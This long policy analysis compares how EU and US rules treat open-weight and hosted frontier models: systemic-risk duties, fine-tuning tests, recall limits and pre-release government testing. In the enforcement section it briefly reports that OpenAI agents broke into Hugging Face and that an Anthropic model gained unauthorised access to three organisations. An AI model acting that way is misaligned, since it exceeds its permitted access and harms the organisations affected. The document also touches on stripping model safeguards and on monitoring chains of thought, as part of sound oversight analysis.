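Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply parts for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models.

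Article 25(4) is hard to reconcile with the exemption in Article 53(2). The developer of Model A may be exempt from giving information to companies in general but still have to give it to a company that builds Model A into a hiring system. It's unclear how this would work for downloads, since the developer may never learn that the company exists. A company planning to build a high-risk system on open weights should therefore find out early whether the developer is willing to sign an agreement to provide this information.

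### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the Act from 27 July 2026. It did not amend Article 2(12) or Articles 51 to 55, so the exemption for models, its conditions and the 10^25 presumption are unchanged. It also did not amend the guidelines, which are the source of the 10^23 indication and the one-third rule.

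The Omnibus replaced the main paragraph of Article 25(4). The new text lists AI models among the things a supplier may provide and contains the open-source relief described above. Breaches of that paragraph can now lead to fines. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which include Article 25. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

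The Omnibus also adds two bans to Article 5, and Article 2(12) doesn't exempt open-source systems from them. From 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market an AI system intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without significant technical modification, if it lacks reasonable safeguards.

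An open-source developer whose image generator could do this will need evidence that the safeguards it ships work against ordinary users. The EU's recitals make some allowance for open release, since the corrections expected after misuse must be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system.

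## What the EU requires of models with systemic risk

The developer of Model B, the larger of the two invented examples, has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception. The AI Act words those duties the same way for hosted models and models with published weights. The Code of Practice, which explains how to meet them, mentions published weights in a few places. One of those provisions mainly helps developers that keep their weights private.

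### Notification and the four duties

The deadline for notifying the Commission depends on training, so it is the same for open-weight and hosted release. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training takes considerable planning, so a developer will often know that its model will cross the threshold well before the model is ready to release. According to the recital, early notice matters especially for models that developers plan to open-source, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to implement after release.

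The European Commission's text of *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. A reviewer can check the list, but a model's absence proves little because the Commission may not know about the model yet.

The main duties are in Article 55. According to RGPD's *Article 55* and the rest of the legal text, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it do harm), and document the tests
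- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These duties are the same for open-weight and hosted models. The Act itself sets no threshold for how much risk is too much.

### From risk identification to the model report

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments. A developer that signs the code starts by writing a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market.

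The developer then identifies the risks. It must consider four for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. The developer considers the form of release at this step, because the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the release strategy and how easily attackers can remove a model's guardrails.

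In evaluations, testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios could. Those attackers may have little more than clever prompts if the model is hosted without fine-tuning access, but they can retrain it if the weights are published, so testers should then run an adversarial fine-tuning test. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Testers must also check how well the safeguards work under attack, and do so more thoroughly the more the developer's case for release depends on them.

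The developer uses the results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its ability, or people get round the safeguards. All three are harder to rule out once the weights are public.

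An example with invented figures shows how the margin can change a decision. Suppose a developer considers cyber risk unacceptable once its model can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks. The hosted model completes 35%, and the developer adds a margin of only 5 points because it can respond to new attack methods as they appear. The total of 40% is acceptable. After fine-tuning, the same model completes 44%, and the developer adds 10 points for improvements that outsiders might make later. The total for the open release is 54%, so it can't go ahead without further mitigation.

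The Code doesn't set the 50% or either margin. Developers choose their own criteria and justify them to the AI Office, so two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

Signatories must also use qualified evaluators who are independent of the company. A developer can skip this step if its model counts as "similarly safe". It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Tests of that version are especially useful evidence for an open release because people who download the model may soon be using something similar.

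The developer then puts its case in a model report, which includes:

- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all the evaluation results that matter for the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
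- any available reports by the outside evaluators.

The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model reaches the market, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. A developer that followed K3's schedule, with eleven days between the hosted launch and the weights, could therefore publish the weights before the full report was due.

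### When the weights come later

A developer that launches a hosted model and later publishes its weights may have to update its model report. The Code requires an update when something has seriously undermined the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If those reasons included the host's filters, publishing the weights would surely require an update.

It's less clear whether the developer must finish the update before publishing the weights. When a "deliberate change to a model" triggers an update, the developer must complete the update and a full risk assessment before making the change available. A developer could argue that publishing weights changes only who has the model, so this rule doesn't apply. But under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and delaying the update until the weights are public would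 defeat that aim.

A reviewer can check whether the developer's first report already covered the open release. The report should describe every version the developer plans to release. If it assessed only the hosted service, the developer hasn't yet produced the evidence for publishing the weights.

### What the Code says about downloadable weights

The Code lists staged access as one optional safety mitigation. Its examples include limiting API access to vetted users and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

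A provision on monitoring is slightly more demanding for hosts. One of its example methods, for models whose weights aren't public, is monitoring things that outsiders can't see, such as a hidden chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). Anyone who runs a downloaded model can usually read that reasoning.

The security commitment has the largest concession. Signatories must protect model weights against theft by, at minimum, a team of roughly ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must do so until they publish or securely delete the weights. But a model is exempt altogether if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download.

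The reasoning behind this exemption is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. The exemption mostly benefits hosts, because a developer that publishes its weights no longer needs to guard them. Another company's open release can end a host's commitment to protect its own weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed frontier, so a leading hosted model could qualify for the exemption within half a year of its launch.

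The exemption doesn't specify whether the hosted model must be inferior at everything or only overall, and a model that is weaker on average may still be better at biology. The Act also has no matching exemption. It requires adequate security for every systemic-risk model, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### Comparison with "similarly safe" models

For each systemic risk, a developer can also reduce its duties by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. The reference model must either have reached the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment and had its model report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

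The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It creates no materially different risk scenario.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk.
3. It has no other known difference that could materially increase the risk, for example in its safeguards.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't need to send the AI Office a new report every six months.

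Open weights make it easier for a developer to use another company's model as the reference. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough about a model if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, "including the model parameters". The developer can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but perhaps not the training details or the results of earlier tests.

The comparison is much harder to use when the reference model is hosted and the new model is open. Suppose Model B's developer has already assessed a hosted version and now wants to publish the same weights. The benchmark scores are the same, but downloaders can remove the safeguards, so the open version probably fails the third condition. This problem doesn't arise if the reference model's weights are already public.

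A safe reference model can later lose its status, for example if someone discovers it is dangerous. The developer of the new model then has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. A developer that hosts its model could restrict access in the meantime, but one that published the weights would be doing the missing tests on a model that thousands of people might already have.

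### Monitoring, incidents and correction

The developer's duties continue after release, and here the two forms of release differ most in practice.

| Task | What a host can do | What a publisher of weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Study logs and accounts on its own service | Collect feedback and watch forums, code repositories and known malware |
| Trace an incident | Retrieve the inputs and outputs, if it kept them | Ask victims, police and other hosts for what they have |
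| Correct a fault | Change the model for everyone or shut it down | Publish a new version and hope that users install it |
| Prevent a repeat | Ban the user and add a filter | Warn others and apply the lesson to the next model |
| Protect the weights | Keep them secure for as long as they exist | Keep them secure until publication |

The Code accepts all the monitoring methods in the right-hand column. It also protects independent evaluators, within limits, from retaliation for publishing their findings. This should help open-weight developers in particular, since outside researchers can study the weights without asking. But such research doesn't show how criminals use the model. A developer that also hosts its open-weight model must monitor use there, but people with harmful plans have good reason to run a private copy.

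Suppose an attacker uses Model B to break into a hospital's network. The model's developer must send an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. If the developer hosts the model, it may find the attacker's account in its logs, ban it, and explain to the AI Office which safeguard failed. If the attacker used a downloaded copy, the developer may first learn of the attack from news reports.

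The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that never finds out does not have to report. To limit this, the Code requires signatories to look at sources such as police and media reports and to tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents. The final report should contain a root-cause analysis, including the inputs the attacker used. Developers only have to provide what they know, so a report on an open-weight incident could leave much of this analysis blank and still comply.

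### What withdrawal and recall can achieve

If a model turns out to be too dangerous, the European Commission can fine its provider. Under *Article 93*, it may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Broadly, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall tries to take back or disable what users already have.

For a hosted model, both can work almost completely. The developer closes the service to new customers, then switches it off for existing ones. If another company hosts the model under contract, the developer may need that company's help. Neither step would stop someone who has stolen the weights from running the model.

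Withdrawing published weights means removing the official download page and asking sites such as Hugging Face to delete copies, which may deter companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators. In a recall, the provider can do little more than ask people to delete their files. Article 93 is also addressed to providers, so a request to the original developer wouldn't by itself oblige an unrelated cloud company to stop hosting a copy.

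The Commission can achieve more before the weights are public. It may talk to the developer first and make any mitigation measures the developer offers legally binding. A binding promise to withhold the weights until further tests are complete would protect people far better than a recall six months after release.

### Who has signed the Code

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. Several of them, including Mistral AI, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, have published model weights. But many of their open models are probably too small for the safety chapter to apply.

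Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI were not on the list of signatories, so the Code's detailed provisions on open weights don't apply to the developers of several of the strongest downloadable models, such as K3 and GLM-5.3. If these companies have models with systemic risk on the EU market and don't follow a European harmonised standard, *Article 55* requires them to show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission asks non-signatories to report how they intend to comply.

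Z.AI, for example, might offer the framework it developed with Concordia AI. The AI Office would then have to decide whether a method it didn't help design gives as much protection as the Code. That is harder than checking whether a signatory completed the agreed steps, and often nobody can withdraw these models once they are released.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 experts supports it, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement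 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), so the office will probably have to rely heavily on what developers submit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

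Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's requests and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48 says the replies from about 30 companies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that group to copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more detailed, so it would be rash to conclude that the Commission asked 30 companies for evidence of safety. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, and a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

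The publicly known safety cases concern developers of hosted models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes the AI Office's requests about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found the two companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

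The Commission can also test models itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk or when the provider's documents are insufficient, and providers that refuse access risk a fine. The Commission is building secure environments for such tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The EU can start evaluating an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has been evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure infrastructure without negotiating special access, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. The work is part of a scientific comparison that also covers American and European models, not an enforcement case. It lets the EU check the claims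 of developers that haven't signed the Code, but only after the weights are published.

### How much testing the EU can justify

The Commission can't demand every test that might be informative. Mougán and colleagues applied the proportionality test to AI evaluations in *Science* in February 2026. The test requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and these conditions can justify different demands for hosted and open release.

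A requirement to test a model after fine-tuning suits an open-weight release because people who download the model can fine-tune it themselves. The test is much less relevant to a hosted model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune, unless the regulator is worried that the weights could be stolen.

Even a suitable test may be unnecessary. If testers have drawn out all of a model's abilities and found nothing dangerous, an expensive study of how long its refusals last may add nothing. The Code applies the same logic in its "similarly safe" comparison, which drops outside evaluation when a new model adds no material risk. But for a capable model about to become public, it's hard to think of a lighter substitute for the fine-tuning test, because later monitoring can't undo the release.

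Whether a test is proportionate can depend on the developer's size. Twenty business days of testing looks modest for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but could seriously burden a small laboratory. The Code partly accounts for this by letting smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

Regulators have some discretion in complex cases but no agreed methods for using it, so the proportionality test is more useful for identifying a poor justification than for deciding how many tests to require or how much they may cost. A regulator that wants extra evidence before an open release should be able to name a risk that the hosted version doesn't have and explain why a cheaper test wouldn't detect it.

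## How the 2024 NTIA report set the burden of proof

The US government's main study of open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended that developers stay free to publish weights unless evidence showed that the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a developer must make the case that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before releasing it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote the report as advice to the president, so the study imposed no duties on developers.

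### The mandate and the consultation

President Biden ordered the study in section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), public weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation but substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce had 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage these risks and benefits.

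The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against these uses.

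NTIA had doubts about using size as a criterion. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small for the definition but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules had only hundreds of millions of parameters.

In the Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA asked the public, among other things, which evaluations could reveal the risks of publishing a model's weights, how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone could regain control of weights already public. Comments were due by 27 March, and NTIA received 332.

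### What counted as a marginal risk

Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should judge open weights by their marginal risks and benefits. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than with a comparable closed model.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

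Suppose a new open-weight model can produce instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium. The risk fails the first condition if hosted models produce them just as readily, the second if a search engine finds them, and the third if people can already download a model that produces them. NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to policies that would restrict weights, since withholding one model achieves little when an equivalent is available. It added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another one.

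From the evidence available in 2024, NTIA could confirm little marginal risk. It concluded that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because hackers already had free tools, and thought phishing might be the largest near-term problem.

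NTIA accepted that attackers could remove safeguards and cited research in which removing them from a Llama 2 model cost less than $200. It doubted whether attackers would gain much by doing so.

That doubt was reasonable in 2024 but has much less support now. In 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks, and Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its hosted Claude Opus 4.6 could help state weapons programmes. Neither finding alone meets all three of NTIA's conditions, but NTIA's statements about what models could do are out of date.

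### The three options

The first option NTIA considered was to restrict the weights of certain models. The government could ban their publication, control their export, require licences or make developers widen access in stages. Supporters argued that this would make it harder for criminals and hostile states to adapt powerful models. NTIA's main objections were that restrictions would hamper research, including safety research, and could push investment abroad. Restrictions would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters thought that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. In an endnote to its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA suggests that a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.

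The second option was to leave weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond. This would preserve the benefits of openness and give the government time to hire experts and develop tests. But monitoring costs money, and companies would have to disclose information that could be commercially sensitive. NTIA warned that a badly run programme could spend public money without reducing the risks much.

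Under the third option, the government would leave open models alone or promote them through subsidies and procurement. This would burden developers least. However, NTIA thought that it would limit the government's ability to understand new risks or prepare for them, and that subsidies for openness might make those risks worse.

### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA's 2024 report concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. The finding is neutral, but the policy NTIA drew from it puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because developers may publish weights when neither side can prove its case.

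NTIA said that future limits on publishing weights "should require significant evidence of risk", and that the government should consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Under this standard, a developer doesn't have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks before it publishes.

NTIA's main argument for this default was that banning open models in 2024 would have made it harder to find out whether a ban was justified, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about these models by using them. NTIA also cited the benefits of openness and a long US tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology.

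The obvious counterargument is that a release is permanent and a delay isn't, which seems to favour waiting when the risks are uncertain.

Which argument is stronger depends on how bad the worst plausible mistake would be. Publishing a model that can do little harm is a low-risk way to learn about it. But if a model might help someone start an epidemic, the harm from publishing it could far outweigh the value of what people learn, and testers can learn much of that privately before release. NTIA's default was therefore easier to defend for the models of 2024 than for much more capable ones.

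NTIA also placed the burden of proof on the government, which could not yet meet it. The report admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively. Without that capacity, a lack of evidence might mean only that nobody had looked properly. The argument for leaving weights unrestricted therefore depended on the monitoring programme.

### The monitoring cycle

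NTIA recommended a cycle in which the government collects evidence, evaluates it against thresholds and acts if necessary.

NTIA recommended that the government encourage outside audits of certain closed models and require them where it had the authority. NTIA was most interested in closed models that were more capable than the best open ones, because their abilities would probably appear in open models later. It also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and to publish the results where possible. So although NTIA opposed restrictions, it recommended a form of extra evidence before some open releases.

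For each risk, the government would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its environment. Others would be social, such as how widely people use a system or how easily they can buy the materials for a weapon.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one. They would also better define which models need attention. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including training compute, training data, performance on particular tasks and the number of people affected.

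Technical progress complicates these definitions. If small models become more capable, there is a case for lowering the size threshold. But if training becomes so cheap that many people can do it, a broad rule may be impossible to enforce.

The strongest response would be to ban all public access to a model, including hosted access. A milder one would allow hosting but forbid publishing the weights. The government could also require a licence before release, or make hosting platforms remove restricted weights. NTIA suggested that existing export law might provide some of these powers but did not examine the legal question in detail.

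Many possible responses, such as better phishing filters, controls on dangerous materials and limits on access to weapons-related datasets, don't involve the model. NTIA expected such measures to be the most effective in many cases.

A table in an appendix shows how a decision might work for the risk that AI helps someone in the United States make a weapon. Its two indicators are how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. NTIA meant the table to illustrate the process and did not propose the thresholds in it.

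| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's graduate or hobbyist | Master's graduate | Doctorate holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
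| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models of a particular class. "Materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means placing security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with, for example, biological data.

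Suppose testers find that a model enables someone with a relevant master's degree to make a weapon, using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The agency would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, the table suggests no action. If a later model gave the same help to a hobbyist, the agency would consider restricting models even if the supplier were heavily regulated.

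The table doesn't include NTIA's test of marginal risk. An open-weight model and a hosted one that help the same people would fall in the same cell, even if the host could block most dangerous requests. An agency would have to compare the two models outside the table before restricting only the open one.

### Can the evidence arrive in time?

NTIA conceded that its approach had a serious timing problem. Most research on what models can do uses models that developers have already released, so the evidence for restricting weights might appear only after a dangerous model is public.

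NTIA's third condition makes this worse. If criminals use an open-weight model to cause serious harm, that is good evidence that the model was dangerous. But its weights are already public, so releasing a similar model adds little marginal risk. Evidence from open models therefore tends to come too late to justify restricting them, and a strong case for restriction has to rest on a forecast.

NTIA chose to base its forecast of open models' capabilities on closed models. If a leading hosted model can do something dangerous, an open model will probably be able to do it later, and the government can use the interval to prepare. This works only if, before the open model arrives, testers find the capability, officials decide how to respond, and the response takes effect.

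In 2024, commenters disagreed about how much time that would leave. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated the lag at about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI said six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the lag was shrinking. It calculated that an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but that Meta's Llama 2 had taken about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

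Epoch AI and UK AISI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag closed ones by around four months in general ability and roughly half a year on cyber tasks. Biden's order allowed about nine months just to consult the public and write a report. A government that started from nothing when a capability appeared in a closed model would probably finish after open-weight models had caught up.

Preparation could make a large difference, as an example with invented figures shows:

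| Stage | Without preparation | With thresholds and powers in place |
|---|---|---|
| Testers confirm the capability | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Officials decide on a response | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| The response takes effect | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |

With a lag of four months, or about 17 weeks, the unprepared government would finish three weeks late and the prepared one seven weeks early. Testing the closed model a month before its launch would give either government roughly four more weeks. With a six-month lag, as on cyber tasks, even the unprepared government would finish in time, though not by much. So NTIA's reply can still work, but only if the government has its tests, thresholds and legal powers ready beforehand.

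The forecast can also fail because an average lag doesn't guarantee a warning for every capability, and a specialised open model may have no closed predecessor. In its comment to NTIA, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Tests of leading chatbots would not have predicted this.

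Testing a closed model with its safeguards on can also give false reassurance about a comparable open model, because people who download the open model can remove its refusals.

Even a timely and accurate warning may not lead to an effective restriction, because several of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. The US government can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing, and NTIA said that restrictions depend heavily on agreement between countries. The warning is more useful for defence, because software companies can fix vulnerabilities and suppliers can tighten checks on dangerous materials no matter who publishes the model.

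### What became of the advice

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) also directed two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. NTIA's report had created no rules, so there was little in it to repeal. The larger loss was section 4.2(a) of the order, which had provided for the government to collect developers' red-teaming results for certain dual-use models. NTIA had cited this as a significant step towards better evidence.

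America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, encourages open-source and open-weight models because they help start-ups, academic researchers and organisations that can't send sensitive data to an outside company. It also argues that American open models could become global standards, which would give them geopolitical value. The plan leaves the decision to publish weights with the developer and says the government should create a supportive environment for them. Its proposals include giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power and having NTIA encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

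This is close to NTIA's third option, but the plan also includes part of the second, since it calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan does not require developers to produce extra evidence before they publish weights.

The government now carries out part of the first step in NTIA's cycle. CAISI tests models, and it tested K3 before the weights were public. Government access to closed models before release is voluntary. *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, a news item from the National Association of Manufacturers, says that companies could begin giving the government access to powerful models a month before release under a June 2026 order. That could give the government more lead time, but it falls short of the compulsory audits that NTIA wanted the government to consider.

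Much less seems to be in place for the second and third steps. The best-known public estimates of the runway come from Epoch AI and the British government. The US government doesn't appear to have published a set of risk files with thresholds and planned responses, or criteria for which models need testing before their weights become public. It also has no evident procedure for restricting weights after a worrying test result. These preparations would save the most time in the example above, and they matter more than they did in 2024 because the lag is now only a few months.

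## Federal testing before release in the United States since June 2026

Since June 2026 the US government has invited developers to let it test the AI models that are best at hacking before release. Taking part is voluntary. According to press reports, the programme excludes open-weight models, even though NTIA advised the government in 2024 to set criteria for testing models before their weights became public.

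### The order of 2 June

President Trump created the programme in an executive order. Section 3 of the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models reach it. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

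- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the planned release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If partners received a model four weeks before everyone else, the government could start testing it 58 days before the public could use it. This schedule suits a hosted model because the developer can admit users in stages. A developer that releases weights directly to the public has no partner stage, and the order doesn't specify how to count the 30 days in that case.

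According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, which would just fit into 30 days but not 14.

Section 3 also says that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" and "distribution" describe an open-weight release at least as well as a hosted one. But the clause limits only what agencies can do under Section 3, and the government has other powers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the administration imposed export controls in June that forced Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The administration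 also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

Developers therefore have good reason to cooperate, and MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only". The threat is most effective against hosts, which can shut off a model on request, as Anthropic did. It affects developers of open weights only until they publish the weights.

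The order doesn't mention open weights. Its threshold depends on a model's cyber capabilities, so it applies equally to open-weight and hosted release. The reported difference in treatment comes from the framework that the agencies wrote afterwards.

### The August framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported. An official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but gave no details. On 4 August, White House officials discussed it with AI companies in a closed meeting. Three news organisations then reported an exemption for open models, all relying on unnamed sources:

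- **The Wall Street Journal** reported that the framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that open models made by US companies are exempt.
- **POLITICO** cited three people who said that the policy would not apply to open-weight models and would focus on the leading products of US developers. The report is by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.
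- **Bloomberg** reported that officials had told US companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing. Its story appeared in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The reports emphasise different countries but don't contradict one another. Together they imply that the programme covers no open-weight model, wherever it comes from. According to The Wall Street Journal, the programme also excludes closed Chinese models. If so, Kimi K3 would have been outside it even during the eleven days when Moonshot offered the model only as a hosted service, so coverage seems to depend on the developer's nationality as well as the form of release. All three reports concern the same meeting and may share sources, so they are weaker confirmation than three independent accounts.

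Some closed US models may not be tested either. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta. They warned that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

| Question | The June order | The August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering act | A planned release to trusted partners | A planned release |
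| Models covered | Any model the NSA designates for its cyber capabilities | Closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities |
| Evidence | Access to the model, so that the government can test it | The same |
| Examiner and timing | The government, for up to 30 days before partners receive the model | The government, before release |
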